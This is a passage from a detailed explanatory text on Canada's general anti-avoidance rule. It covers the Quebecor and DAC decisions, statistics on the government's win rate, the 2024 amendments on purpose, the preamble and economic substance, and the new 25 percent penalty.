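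Goyette's court had rejected a similar matching argument in *Produits Forestiers Donohue* in 2002. It noted then that Parliament could require losses on shares to take account of a company's property, and had done so in one provision, paragraph 40(2)(h). Goyette wrote that without such legislation, the matching principle did not seem to exist. She reasoned that the government had to identify a purpose that Quebecor's plan defeated, and that a principle Parliament had applied in only one place did not provide one. This comes close to an argument from inaction, but she did not say that Parliament had approved of the plan by leaving the rest of the Act alone.

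### Why Quebecor won and DAC lost

Quebecor also had explicit government statements in its favour. In April 1988, while Parliament was considering section 245, the finance minister published notes explaining that a transfer of losses between related persons would not usually be abusive, even if its main purpose was to save tax. The CRA repeated this position in bulletins in 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2011. Goyette thought *Deans Knight* supported this position too, because the Supreme Court had noted there that the Act lets related companies keep some losses despite a technical change of control. She found it difficult to blame Quebecor for doing what the government had said for years was generally acceptable.

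DAC had no comparable statement. It could show that officials knew some private companies offered a deferral, and that Parliament had written rules for companies that changed status. Neither amounts to telling taxpayers they may change a company's status to avoid tax on a sale they are about to make. The two results are compatible because Quebecor relied on a published position, while DAC relied on an inference from what Parliament had not done.

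But Quebecor's victory also depended on how the government argued its case. The most doubtful part of Quebecor's plan was the use of 9101. The Videotron shares stayed in the group, so the stop-loss rules would normally have suspended the loss. 9101's purchase made possible the taxable winding-up that avoided those rules. At the hearing, the judges asked more than once whether this was abusive, and the government's lawyers said each time that it was not. Goyette wrote, "If there is abuse, it is not what the Crown alleges." The court therefore had no basis for deciding whether the plan had defeated the purpose of the stop-loss rules, and another group that copies the plan cannot count on the same result if the government argues the point.

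## How often the government wins

Every published count puts the government's success rate in section 245 cases at close to half, which is higher than the courts' cautious reading of the rule might suggest. Some critics believe that this caution weakened the rule. Cassidy cites "The Long, Slow, Steady Demise of the General Anti-Avoidance Rule", a 2004 article by Brian Arnold, a tax scholar who has worked on the rule since its beginning. A year later, *Canada Trustco* gave taxpayers the benefit of the doubt.

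### The official counts

Most of the figures come from the CRA and concern the GAAR Committee, which reviews proposed uses of the rule. Lexpert, a Canadian legal magazine, obtained figures up to 2012. Knowledge Bureau's *CRA Gives Guidance on GAAR Rulings* (2013) reported what CRA officials told a Toronto seminar that June. The *2014 Spring Report of the Auditor General of Canada* used data up to September 2013. The latest file totals are in Department of Finance Canada's *Modernizing and Strengthening the General Anti-Avoidance Rule*, the consultation paper that opened the reform process in August 2022.

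| Period from 1988 to | Files considered | Officials favoured the rule | Cases litigated | Government wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,080 | 822 | 45 | 21 |
| June 2013 | 1,125 | 865 | 52 | 26 |
| September 2013 | 1,163 | 897 | 54 | 28 |
| March 2021 | About 1,600 | Over 1,300 | Not given | Not given |

Officials approved using the rule in about three-quarters of the files. In 2012 alone, they approved it in 77 of 80, by the CRA's own analysis. The Auditor General's staff tried to confirm this but could not, because officials had not documented a third of the committee's decisions in the audit period.

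The files also vary in scope. One file may cover many taxpayers over several years, and the Canada Revenue Agency need not refer similar transactions again. Of the 865 files approved by June 2013, section 245 was the main ground for 378 and only a secondary ground, or fallback, for 487.

The newest overall tally is from March 2024. *GAAR in 2024 and Beyond* (MacDonald, 2024) reports that almost 500 judicial decisions had considered the rule and that the government had won about half. That number of decisions is about nine times the CRA's total from 2013. MacDonald, a tax lawyer, linked it to a database search for the rule's name, which would also find procedural rulings and decisions that mention the rule in passing. *The March 2023 GAAR Proposals* (Suarez, 2023) also puts the government's share at roughly half, but counts only cases in which section 245 decided the result. In the Supreme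 Court, the government has won four of six GAAR cases.

The government has done somewhat better lately. The legal directory Chambers lists three Federal Court of Appeal decisions from late 2024 and early 2025 that applied the rule: *Total Energy*, *Madison Pacific* and *Magren*. The government then won *DAC* in 2026. Taxpayers won *Quebecor* and *3295940 Canada*. Counter Tax's *GAAR and Economic Reality* describes the latter case, which involved the sale of a stake in a generic drug business.

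### Canada Trustco and Oxford Properties

The CRA told the 2013 seminar that the government had won 18 cases and lost 13 since *Canada Trustco*. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 8 wins and 13 losses before the judgment, so the government's success rate rose from 38 percent to 58 percent. Lexpert's figures differ slightly but show a similar rise, from 7 wins in 19 cases to 14 in 26.

The CRA attributed its higher success rate to a better understanding of the rule. That may be right, but the Supreme Court may still have weakened the rule. If officials responded to the judgment by dropping the cases they could no longer win, their success rate would rise even though the rule applied to fewer schemes.

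Practitioners noticed a second change after *Oxford Properties*, a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Appeal overturned a taxpayer's victory. At a seminar recorded in Osler's *Current assessing trends* (2019), the firm's lawyers said that taxpayers had won about 54 or 55 percent of cases at each level before the decision, but that the CRA had since won 63 percent in the Tax Court and 86 percent in the Federal Court of Appeal. The appeal court had reversed the Tax Court in 3 of 24 cases over the previous 16 years, and then in 3 of 7 within two years.

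The 86 percent figure is six of seven appeals, a very small sample. The lawyers also began the second period with *Oxford Properties*, the decision that had caught their attention. Without it, the reversals fall to two in six, which is still well above the earlier rate but could easily be chance.

Al Meghji, who had won *Canada Trustco* and lost *Oxford Properties*, said at the seminar that the shift came from judges responding to public anger about whether companies paid their "fair share". He also said that the government had been losing cases that many people thought it should win. Suarez, another practitioner, wrote four years later that it was hard to think of many such cases.

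### Judges and types of transaction

If judges differ in their sympathies, the government's win rate depends partly on who hears the cases. To test this, Li and Hwong (2013), in *GAAR in Action*, collected every Tax Court decision on the rule from 1997 to 2009, along with personal and professional details of the judges. They tentatively concluded that the rule had modestly changed how courts treat tax avoidance, and that a pattern was emerging in the decisions despite considerable uncertainty. They also tentatively concluded that some decisions appeared to reflect a "smell test", because results seemed to vary with a judge's experience on the Tax Court, earlier career, gender and regional ties.

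The third finding is the most striking but also the least certain. Lexpert counted only 45 litigated cases over a longer period, so the study can have covered only a few dozen. Comparing so few cases across four characteristics is likely to produce some differences by chance, and Li and Hwong wrote that their findings were by no means conclusive.

Their second study, Hwong and Li (2020), in *GAAR in Action*, compared Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It sorted transactions into three types devised by the tax scholar Tim Edgar. In the first, the taxpayer creates a deduction or loss, as the neighbours did by selling one bicycle back and forth. In the second, the taxpayer acquires someone else's deduction or loss, as the investors in *Mathew* did. In the third, the taxpayer replaces an arrangement with a similar one that the law taxes less, for instance by taking money out of a company in some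 form other than a dividend.

Edgar argued that judges are poorly equipped to identify avoidance of the third type. This is plausible, because the law often offers two routes to nearly the same result, and a judge may have little basis for deciding that Parliament objected to the one taxed less. Hwong and Li compared the types of transaction and the judges' attributes statistically, and also analysed the three countries' rules and case law. They found modest support for Edgar's claim and for his view that an economic substance test would improve the Canadian rule. If so, an overall win rate combines schemes the courts handle well with schemes they do not.

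### Sham and section 245

Goodmans' *Is Sham A Successful Argument For The Crown?* (2025) examined how often the government succeeds when it alleges a sham. The law firm used a digest of Canadian judgments to find 99 cases since 1988 that raised sham, section 245 or both, and judged success by the outcome at the final stage of appeal.

The government alleged a sham in 27 cases and succeeded on it in 9, or 33 percent. It won 7 of the 16 cases where it argued sham without section 245. Where it argued both, it won on sham in 2 of 11. Section 245 was in issue in 82 cases. The government's success rate under section 245 was about half in the other counts, so that section seems to have served it better than sham has, although the counting methods differ.

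Goodmans suggests that judges may see arguing both sham and section 245 as a last-ditch strategy. A simpler possible reason is that the two arguments contradict each other. Section 245 assumes that the transaction was genuine, so a government that wins on section 245 will normally have lost on sham. The sample is also small, and three more wins in the 11 cases would have raised the government's success rate to 45 percent.

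### Which disputes reach a judge

By June 2013 the courts had decided 52 cases, about 6 percent of the number of files the committee had approved. Both sides influence which cases are decided. A taxpayer with an obviously abusive scheme will often pay or settle to avoid legal fees. One with a good defence may also give up, because a winner recovers only part of its costs. The government decides when to invoke the rule. Suarez points out that the government also largely controls the order in which cases reach court, so it can establish a provision's purpose in a case with helpful facts and rely on that finding in harder ones.

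An invented example shows how much this can hide. The CRA applies section 245 to 100 transactions, and the government has a 90 percent chance of winning a strong case, 50 percent for a close one and 10 percent for a weak one. Most of the 100 cases are strong under a strict version of the rule, while half are weak under a lenient version.

| | Strong | Close | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments under the strict rule | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
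| Assessments under the lenient rule | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Cases that reach court under either rule | 10 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Government wins in court | 9 | 10 | 1 | 20 |

If every case went to court, the government would win 70 under the strict rule and 38 under the lenient one. But under the strict rule, 50 taxpayers facing strong cases pay without a trial. Under the lenient rule, only 10 do, and the CRA drops 40 weak cases. Ten close cases settle under either rule. The same 40 disputes reach court under both rules and the government wins half of them, so the difference between the rules would be visible only in the cases that never reached court.

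This also undermines Suarez's argument that the CRA over-reaches because it wins only half of its cases. He wrote that it should win at least 90 percent if it used the rule only against schemes that clearly defeat Parliament's purpose. But taxpayers who expect a 90 percent chance of losing have little reason to go to trial. If most of them pay instead, even a careful tax authority could end up winning only half of its trials.

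The government's win rate also depends on how one counts appeals. *Deans Knight* is one government win if one counts only final results, but two wins and a loss if one counts every court's decision. One scheme can also produce several results. The CRA won three appeals in 2012 and early 2013 against the same plan, in which people shifted value between classes of shares to create artificial losses.

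The Department of Finance's list of 24 losses since *Canada Trustco* has similar problems. It includes *MMV*, which the government won on appeal in 2023, and two cases, *Swirsky* and *Loblaw*, in which the Tax Court did not need section 245 to reach its decision. The list is still useful because it gives the step at which each case failed. The courts found no tax benefit in 6 cases, no avoidance transaction in 7 and no abuse in 11. The benefit of the doubt applies only to abuse, so it cannot explain the other 13 losses.

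### Whether the rule was weak

Practitioners who opposed the reforms compared the government's losses with the total number of assessments under the rule. Mihailovich and Gupta (2023), in *A new era for the Canadian GAAR*, wrote that the tax authority had lost about 24 cases after assessing taxpayers under the rule more than 1,300 times. In a letter to the Department of Finance, *General Anti-Avoidance Rule (“GAAR”) Consultation* (2022), Osler referred to an "overwhelming application success rate" and objected that the government seemed to regard anything short of universal success as a problem.

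The comparison is misleading. The 24 losses are counted from 2005, but the 1,300 assessments are counted from 1988, and the CRA's figures imply another 13 losses in the earlier years. More seriously, the comparison counts every assessment that no court overturned as a success. Some of those disputes were presumably still under way, some may have settled for a fraction of the tax, and in about half of them the CRA relied on section 245 only as a fallback.

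Academics tend to ask whether the rule achieved what Parliament wanted. Geoffrey Loomer, a law professor at the University of Victoria, told the House of Commons Finance Committee that the rule is notoriously difficult to apply (openparliament.ca). He said that Canadian academic writing, particularly Arnold's, generally finds it "has not really done what it was intended to do". After the government won *Deans Knight*, Arnold's *Some Thoughts on Deans Knight, the GAAR, and the Proposed Amendments* (July 2023) still listed the purpose test, the concept of a series of transactions and the rule's relationship with the Duke of Westminster's case among the outstanding issues.

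The Department of Finance called the rule "reasonably effective" and said it deters many aggressive plans. But it conceded that the rule had not ended the cycle in which the government introduces specific measures and taxpayers respond to them.

The Auditor General's report supports that concession. It followed four kinds of aggressive plan that the CRA knew about. The courts stopped one of them, the share plan, by applying section 245. Budgets in 2011 and 2013 stopped two others, which involved retirement savings and the losses of failed technology companies. The fourth moved insurance income offshore, and the CRA had known about it since at least 2000. The committee refused to apply the rule to one such file in 2003 and approved it for another in 2006, but that taxpayer settled before trial, so no court ruled on the plan. The CRA estimated that these plans covered $9.8 billion of income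 from 2006 to 2013. The government announced a specific measure in its 2014 budget. Four plans are not a representative sample, but three of them required specific legislation, which the general rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

The practitioners' best reply is that the rule deters abuse. Cliff Rand, a tax lawyer at Deloitte, told Lexpert that the CRA never sees the transactions people abandon because of the rule. The government could lose half its trials and the rule could still prevent most abuse. Nobody has measured this deterrent effect for Canada in a way that would convince the other side, and the revenue figures help little. The CRA assessed $4.1 billion using the rule in the fiscal years 2016 to 2021, but a senator asked how much it had collected, and the Canada Revenue Agency's *Follow-up to the appearance by the Department of Finance* (2024) says that the agency does not track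 revenue by provision.

The most useful evidence would be the outcome of each of the roughly 1,300 assessments, including whether the taxpayer paid in full, settled and for how much, or won, and whether the CRA withdrew. The data would need to identify the files in which section 245 was the main ground and group taxpayers who used the same plan. If most taxpayers paid in full because of section 245, the practitioners would be largely right about the schemes the CRA caught. Frequent withdrawals and low settlements would support the academics' view.

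Measuring deterrence requires more than court results. Researchers could track how many taxpayers used a particular plan before and after the first judgment against it, and compare the change with the effect of a specific amendment. They would also need audits of randomly chosen large companies to estimate how much avoidance the CRA never detects. If plans kept spreading until Parliament amended the Act, the rule was a weak deterrent, whatever the government's record in court.

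## The 2024 amendments to purpose, preamble and economic substance

According to Martin's *What's new?*, the Department of Finance announced on November 30, 2020 that it would change section 245. Parliament passed the main changes in June 2024. They lower the threshold for the purpose test, add a preamble and direct judges to treat a serious lack of economic substance as a sign of abuse.

### From the first announcement to the final text

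The government repeated its promise in the 2021 and 2022 budgets, as EY's *Finance releases general anti-avoidance rule consultation and paper* (2022) notes. The Department of Finance Canada's *General Anti-Avoidance Rule Consultation* ran from August 9 to September 30, 2022, and invited comments on a paper on possible changes.

MacDonald describes three of these ideas that the government later dropped. One would have named purposes that do not count as genuine. Another would have widened the word "transaction" to include a mere choice. The third would have given the government the benefit of the doubt when a provision's purpose was unclear, which would have reversed the rule from *Canada Trustco*.

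The remaining proposals went through three versions. Fasken's *Revised proposals to amend the general anti-avoidance rule* (2023) compares the first two, and Martin compares the second with the bill.

| Version | Schemes the government had foreseen | Effect of a significant lack of economic substance |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, March 28, 2023 | The preamble says the rule covers them | It "tends to indicate" abuse |
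| Draft legislation, August 4, 2023 | The statement is gone | Judges presume abuse unless the taxpayer rebuts it |
| Bill C-59, November 30, 2023 | The statement is still absent | It is an "important consideration" that "tends to indicate" abuse |

The economic substance test therefore became stricter in August and milder in November, ending slightly stricter than it began. Bill C-59 became law on June 20, 2024, according to Doane Grant Thornton's *What does Bill C-59 mean for you or your business?* (2024).

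### Tax benefits that nobody has used yet

Parliament had already made one change in 2022. Courts had held that a tax attribute, an amount such as paid-up capital that enters into a later tax calculation, was not a tax benefit until someone used it to reduce tax. MacDonald writes that the amendment effectively overruled a 2018 Federal Court of Appeal decision, *1245989 Alberta Ltd.*

An example from the Canada Revenue Agency shows why the government wanted the change. A man's shares in a holding company are worth $4 million but have paid-up capital of $1. The holding company's subsidiary transfers property worth $925,000 to it in exchange for new shares of the same class. The new paid-up capital spreads across the whole class, so the man's shares now have about $750,000 of it, although he has invested nothing more. He can later take that amount out tax-free, but he has saved no tax yet.

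Since 2022, a tax benefit has included the "reduction, increase or preservation of an amount" that could affect tax later. The Minister can also fix such an amount by issuing a notice of determination, which the taxpayer can dispute in the same way as an assessment. The Minister therefore no longer has to wait for the taxpayer to use the amount. MacDonald worries that people may now have to fight over amounts they would never have used.

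### One of the main purposes

Under the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* as it stood on June 19, 2024, section 245 did not apply to a transaction if one could reasonably consider that the taxpayer undertook it "primarily" for genuine non-tax purposes. In the current text, this step excludes a transaction only if one can reasonably consider that obtaining the tax benefit "is not one of the main purposes".

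Suppose a man buys a bicycle mainly for exercise, but also because a tax deduction makes it affordable. The purchase would not have been an avoidance transaction under the old test, because exercise was his primary purpose, but it is one under the new test because the deduction was another main purpose. He still keeps the deduction if he rides the bicycle to work, since Parliament meant the deduction to encourage that. The lower threshold means that more transactions are subject to the abuse test, but meeting the threshold does not make a transaction abusive.

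Fasken saw no intended difference between the budget's wording of this test and the August wording that Parliament enacted. The two could still differ in a close case, where one could reasonably say that the deduction was a main purpose of the purchase and just as reasonably say that it was not. The purchase would seem to be an avoidance transaction under the budget's version, as Fasken describes it, but not under the enacted version. Duff had seen a similar difference in 2005, when Parliament removed the double negative from the abuse test. In this test, the drafters kept a double negative. The Department of Finance Canada wrote in its *Explanatory Notes Relating to the Income Tax Act* (2023) that the amendment's "sole intended effect" was to change the threshold.

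Practitioners doubted that the change would matter much. Mondaq's *2023 Federal Budget Selected Tax Measures* pointed out that abuse decides the vast majority of cases. Suarez, writing in the same newsletter as MacDonald, thought the old threshold had rarely stopped the government. But the Department of Finance's list shows 24 government losses since *Canada Trustco*, 7 of them because the courts found no avoidance transaction. Under the new wording, the government might have shown an avoidance transaction in some of those 7 cases, but it would still have had to establish abuse.

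MacDonald also raises a case that the new wording does not clearly settle. A regulator orders a company to sell an asset, and the company picks the method of sale that incurs the least tax. Because the government dropped its proposal to count a mere choice as a transaction, the company could argue that a judge should look only at its reason for selling, which was the regulator's order.

### The preamble and foreseen schemes

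In 1987, practitioners persuaded the government to remove a declaration of purpose from its first draft of section 245. Parliament has now added one. It states in the first half of subsection 245(0.1) that the rule denies the benefit of abusive avoidance transactions "while not preventing taxpayers from obtaining tax benefits contemplated by Parliament". The second half describes the rule as a balance between the government's responsibility to protect the tax base and keep the system fair, and taxpayers' need for certainty when they plan.

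The enacted text omits the budget's statement about foreseen strategies. The law firm Stikeman Elliott (2023) explained that the government had meant to prevent taxpayers from arguing that section 245 could not apply to a practice officials knew was common. The department decided that the statement was unnecessary because the Supreme Court had confirmed in *Deans Knight* that the rule is not limited to unforeseen situations. It added that Parliament had repealed several specific anti-avoidance rules when it enacted section 245, which shows that Parliament expected the general rule to deal with schemes it already knew about.

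The government's position on foreseen schemes therefore depends on a precedent, not the statute. A taxpayer might still cite the preamble's reference to benefits "contemplated by Parliament" and argue that Parliament contemplated any gap it knew about and left open. The department anticipated this argument too, and answered in its notes that Parliament contemplates the rationale of a measure, not every transaction that people might build from it. That explanation fits *Deans Knight*, but it is not in the Act.

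The preamble also puts the fairness of the tax system on the government's side of the balance, whereas judges had usually cited fairness, along with certainty and predictability, in support of taxpayers. The department explains that avoidance is unfair because it shifts the tax burden to people who are unwilling or unable to avoid tax.

Colin Romano and Katy Pitch, tax lawyers whose article appeared alongside MacDonald's, thought this would require judges to guess at public opinion. They quoted Justice Rothstein, who told a conference in 2013, "I don't even understand what fairness means in the tax context." But they expected the preamble to have little effect, because Justice Rowe had held in *Deans Knight* that fairness and certainty play no independent role in the analysis. The department repeated Rowe's view in its notes and added that the preamble is not part of the test. Gowling WLG's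 *Budget 2023 GAAR amendments* suggests that judges may not need a reminder to consider purpose after *Deans Knight*.

### The economic substance test

Under the new test, a judge first decides whether the avoidance transaction, or the series that includes it, is "significantly lacking in economic substance". If it is, subsection 245(4.1) makes this an important consideration that tends to indicate abuse. The judge must still decide whether the transaction defeats the purpose of the provisions.

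Subsection 245(4.2) lists three indicators:

- **Unchanged position.** All or substantially all of the taxpayer's opportunity for gain and risk of loss stays the same. The judge counts the taxpayer together with people who are not at arm's length, such as companies in the same group, unless their economic interests largely conflict. The Act gives four possible causes, which are a circular flow of funds, offsetting financial positions, the timing of steps, and an accommodation party.
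- **Small return.** When the taxpayer entered into the transaction, the expected value of the tax benefit was greater than the expected non-tax return. Tax savings in other countries do not count as a return.
- **Tax purpose.** The entire, or almost entire, purpose was to obtain the tax benefit.

An accommodation party helps produce the tax benefit, often for a fee, without taking on much economic risk. The department illustrates the second indicator with a deal that saves $150 in tax and has a 2 percent chance of earning $1,000. The expected return of $20 is less than the tax saving, so the deal meets the indicator even though it could be very profitable.

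The neighbours who sell one bicycle back and forth meet all three indicators. At the end of the week the woman has her bicycle and the man has his money, as they did at the start. Neither has earned anything, and they made the sales only to get the deduction.

One indicator may be enough, because under the enacted text the indicators may include "any of the following" and are not limited to those listed. The law firm Miller Thomson had pointed out that the "and" in an earlier draft seemed to make the list a single requirement with several parts. The law does not set how many indicators a judge should find, or how to weigh one that clearly applies against two that do not.

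Miller Thomson also asked whether a transaction that has economic substance should be presumed not to be abusive. The department answered that the ordinary abuse test applies. This is sensible, because a transaction can have real effects and still defeat a provision's purpose. The investors in *Mathew* lost even though they had paid substantial amounts for interests in a partnership that held real mortgages.

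The result can also depend on which steps the judge examines. In one of the department's examples, Emma has agreed to sell her catering business. She moves it into a new company, then immediately sells the shares so that an exemption for small business shares covers her $500,000 gain. Moving the business into the company changes almost nothing by itself, but the sale gives her cash for it. The department would examine the two steps together and find economic substance.

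By contrast, it would separately examine an internal reorganization that a company uses to raise the tax cost of assets before selling them, because the reorganization is not integral to the sale. This distinction is hard to apply, since Emma could also have sold her business without forming a company. Her case is easier mainly because the department can show that Parliament intended people like her to have the exemption.

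### Why ordinary savings accounts are still safe

A tax-free savings account (TFSA) lets a Canadian earn investment income without paying tax on it. If someone moves $100 into one from a taxable account, their chance of gain and risk of loss may not change, and saving tax may be their only reason. The move could therefore meet at least two of the indicators. Section 245 still doesn't deny the tax benefit, because the move is not abusive. Parliament created TFSAs to encourage saving, and they would be useless if section 245 denied the benefit of every deposit. A more elaborate scheme could still abuse the TFSA rules.

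The department applies the same reasoning to an investor who loses money on purpose. Mining companies can issue flow-through shares, which pass the deductions for their exploration costs to investors. In the department's example, Carly pays $100 for a share that is worth $83.33 without the tax advantages, and sells it as soon as she is allowed to. She loses $16.67 on the share but saves a net $39.35 in federal tax, so she gains $22.68. The department thinks the transaction arguably lacks economic substance but is clearly not abusive, because Parliament designed the shares to help companies pay for exploration.

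Transfers of losses within a corporate group can also be allowed under the amended rule. The department accepts that they may leave the group's economic position unchanged, and says this would weigh strongly towards a finding of abuse. But the Act allows related companies to use some of one another's losses, so the group could show that its transaction fits that policy. A taxpayer in Quebecor's position would now have to overcome this factor, which did not apply in Quebecor's case, but could still rely on the government's statements about related companies.

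These examples answer Estey's concern in *Stubart* that an anti-avoidance rule might catch people who respond to a tax incentive as Parliament hoped. The purpose of a savings incentive is easy to find. Disputes are more likely when a taxpayer relies on a technical provision with little explanation behind it, because it is harder to show that Parliament wanted the result.

### The Canada Trustco trailers under the new text

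In Canada Trustco (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the lack of a non-tax purpose was "insufficient by itself" to establish abuse. If Canada Trustco bought the same trailers today, the analysis would run as follows.

| Question | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a tax benefit? | Yes | Yes |
| Was there an avoidance transaction? | Yes, undisputed at the Supreme Court | Yes |
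| Did the company's chance of gain and risk of loss stay largely the same? | No separate test | Very likely |
| Was the expected tax benefit greater than the non-tax return? | No separate test | Probably |
| Was the purpose almost entirely tax? | No separate test | Uncertain |
| Was it abusive? | No | Uncertain, but more likely than before |

The department wrote that the first indicator's "circular flow of funds" was meant to cover situations like *Canada Trustco*, even if the circle is imperfect because someone keeps a fee. The $97.4 million that Canada Trustco borrowed went back to the Royal Bank on the same day. The rent it was due to receive matched its loan payments, so the two offset each other. Transamerica kept possession of the trailers throughout and retained about $4 million of the purchase price, which makes it look like an accommodation party. Canada Trustco could answer that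 it owned the trailers and had invested $24.9 million of its own money, though a government bond and a guarantee protected most of that investment.

The second indicator depends on how a judge treats the bond. Canada Trustco expected a pre-tax return of about $8.5 million from the bond's growth. The department uses this bond as an example of a purchase that does not give a series economic substance. If a judge leaves it out, Canada Trustco paid $5.9 million in fees and gained nothing but tax savings. Canada Trustco could reply that the bond was essential to the deal because it secured the money the company was to get back.

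If the bond does count, the judge has to value a tax deferral. At an illustrative tax rate of 40 percent, Canada Trustco's $98 million of deductions would postpone $39.2 million of tax. If the company took all the deductions at once and interest were 5 percent, the use of that money for about four years would be worth $8.5 million. A longer deferral would make the tax benefit larger than the return. Parliament did not specify an interest rate or a method of valuing deferrals, so the two sides' experts would probably choose different assumptions.

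The third indicator is the hardest to predict. The officer who recommended the deal had praised the returns from "generating CCA deductions", which supports the government's case. But Canada Trustco already had a large leasing business and wanted a lease of about $100 million. It conceded that the transaction was not primarily for non-tax purposes, but this would not establish that the purpose was almost entirely tax. The government might not need this indicator if it had proved the first.

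Even if the transaction lacked economic substance, the judge would have to return to the purpose of the depreciation rules. The 2005 Court reasoned that Parliament expressly adjusts the cost of property when it wants economic risk to matter. The department now rejects that approach, writing that judges should not start by assuming that substance is irrelevant "unless the rules explicitly say that it matters". A judge could combine this with Rowe's distinction in *Deans Knight* and hold that cost is only the means of measuring an expense that a business really bears.

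Canada Trustco could still rely on the trial judge's finding that leasing this kind of property was an acceptable way to provide cheaper financing, which would make it like someone who puts money into a savings account. The comparison is imperfect because there is clearer evidence that Parliament wanted people to open savings accounts than that it wanted companies to deduct the price of trailers bought with circulating money. The government would probably have the better case, but a judge who kept the 2005 interpretation of the purpose could still rule against it.

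According to Suarez, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce repeatedly asked Finance officials which past decisions they disagreed with. The officials mentioned *Canada Trustco* only to explain how to identify a lack of economic substance, and did not say whether the transaction in that case was abusive. Suarez concluded that judges should treat the amendments as little more than a restatement of existing case law. MacDonald thought the amendments eroded *Canada Trustco* by design. MacDonald's reading fits the text better, because Parliament has told judges that a lack of substance tends to indicate abuse, whereas the Supreme Court had treated it only as one fact to consider.

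### Whether the benefit of the doubt survives

Parliament did not repeal the rule that a taxpayer wins if abuse is unclear. That rule comes from case law rather than the Act, and subsection 245(4), which contains the abuse test, was not reworded. In *Deans Knight*, a year before the amendments passed, Justice Rowe had repeated that abuse must be clear. The government had considered reversing the benefit of the doubt but left this out of the bill. It also dropped a presumption, included in the August draft, that would have made the taxpayer disprove abuse. A judge who wanted to keep the existing rule could reasonably conclude that Parliament would have removed it explicitly if it had meant to.

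The withdrawal of the presumption helps taxpayers less than it seems to. The department explained that judges might have treated the presumption only as a change in who has to prove abuse, when it wanted a lack of substance to count as evidence of abuse. It wrote in its notes that, where substance is lacking, "the starting point would be that there is a misuse or abuse". In *Canada Trustco*, the Court had told judges to start from the opposite assumption, that a benefit within the Act's plain words was acceptable, and it is hard to apply both instructions to the same transaction.

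Judges could reconcile the new test with the old rule by first weighing the lack of substance with the other evidence, and then giving the taxpayer the benefit of any remaining doubt. The Minister would still have to establish abuse, but would need less evidence from other sources. The new test doesn't displace the old rule for transactions with real substance. The rule would probably still formally apply to circular transactions too, but it would help fewer taxpayers. This is the most natural reading because the text changes the evidence without changing the burden of proof, but the department's words about the starting point give the government grounds to argue for a stronger reading.

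The Supreme Court dismissed the 2005 rewording of the abuse test in one sentence and continued to give taxpayers the benefit of the doubt. The 2024 changes would be harder to dismiss so briefly, because they add a new instruction instead of rewording an existing one.

### When the changes apply

Capwell, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-59*, set out the start dates for members of Parliament.

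| Change | Start |
|---|---|
| Lower purpose threshold | Transactions on or after January 1, 2024 |
| Economic substance test | Transactions on or after January 1, 2024 |
| Longer reassessment period | Transactions on or after January 1, 2024 |
| Preamble | June 20, 2024 |
| Penalty | Transactions on or after June 20, 2024 |

Most judgments on the new text will come years after the amendments took effect. A company whose tax year matches the calendar year files its 2024 return in 2025. The CRA then normally has three or four years to reassess it, and three more under the amendments if the company has not disclosed the transaction. An auditor has to take the case to the GAAR Committee before the CRA reassesses, and the taxpayer can then object to the CRA before going to the Tax Court.

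DAC sold its shares in May 2015 and lost its tax benefit in a reassessment in December 2020. The Tax Court ruled in May 2024, and the appeal was decided in February 2026. At that pace, a sale in May 2024 would reach a Tax Court judgment in 2033 and an appeal judgment in 2035. The appeal decisions in *Quebecor* and *DAC* both applied the old text. A judgment on the new text by the end of 2026 would have required an unusually quick assessment and trial. Allison Blackler, a tax lawyer at KPMG Law who also wrote in MacDonald's newsletter, thought Canadians would be lucky to have guidance from the Supreme Court within 15 years.

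Until then, CRA officials will largely decide what the new words mean in practice. Blackler expected the lower threshold to send more cases to the GAAR Committee, which would also have to consider economic substance in each one. Taxpayers can send the committee written arguments but cannot address it in person. She proposed a permanent committee that would hear taxpayers in person, so that its members could develop consistent positions before the courts ruled.

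The Canada Revenue Agency has not fully updated its published guidance to reflect the amendments. It lists three documents on the amended rule. One concerns its 1988 circular and a supplement to it, another concerns taxpayers who deliberately realize gains that have built up on their property, and the third concerns a method that estates use to take money out of a company after a shareholder dies. But on its general guidance page, the agency still says it considers section 245 when a taxpayer acts "mainly" to avoid, defer or reduce tax, which is closer to the old threshold. The page also directs readers to the August 2023 explanatory notes, which describe the presumption of abuse that the government withdrew before Parliament voted.

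## The 2024 penalty and its exemption for disclosed transactions

Until 2024, a taxpayer who lost a case under section 245 paid only the tax that would have been due anyway, plus interest. Geoffrey Loomer told the House of Commons Finance Committee that the resulting attitude was "Oh, let's try it" (openparliament.ca). Parliament has since added a 25 percent penalty, but taxpayers don't pay it if they disclosed the transaction to the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) in time.

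### What losing cost before

In its 2022 consultation paper, the Department of Finance Canada accepted that the CRA cannot detect every abusive plan, and argued that a taxpayer who was caught might lose only professional fees and interest, while the possible saving was large. Suppose a scheme would save $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of being audited and, if audited, a 90 percent chance of failing in court. Before interest and fees, the taxpayer can expect to gain $730,000.

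The Tax Executives Institute, an association of companies' in-house tax staff, disputed the department's argument in *Proposed GAAR Penalty* (2023), a letter to the finance minister. The interest rate was then 9 percent, and disputes under section 245 routinely lasted more than ten years. At that rate, compound interest exceeds the original tax after about eight years. But the taxpayer has the use of the money in the meantime, so the real cost is the difference between 9 percent and what the money earned.

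The Canada Revenue Agency says it may consider applying the Act's penalty for knowing or grossly negligent false statements when a taxpayer disregards court decisions against similar transactions. The institute knew of no reported case in which the agency had tried to combine this penalty with section 245. The older penalty is poorly suited to these cases because someone who follows the Act's wording and reports the figures accurately has not obviously made a false statement.

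### How the penalty works

Subsection 245(5.1) of the current Act sets the penalty at 25 percent of the extra tax that section 245 produces for the year, plus 25 percent of any refundable tax credits lost. Refundable credits are those the government pays even to someone who owes no tax. On DAC's $239,219 of extra tax, the penalty would have been about $59,800.

DAC's plan only postponed tax, but the penalty would still have applied to the whole amount postponed. If its owner had planned to take the money out after two years, having the use of $239,219 at 5 percent interest would have been worth about $24,500, less than half the penalty. The penalty is therefore harsher on short deferrals than on permanent savings. Capwell and colleagues point out that the penalty is zero when the tax benefit is an attribute that nobody has yet used to reduce tax. For example, someone who inflates a company's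 paid-up capital and is caught before taking the money out pays no penalty.

Any gross negligence penalty for the same transaction reduces the new one. A taxpayer who owes $100,000 for gross negligence and would otherwise owe $250,000 under subsection 245(5.1) pays $250,000 in total.

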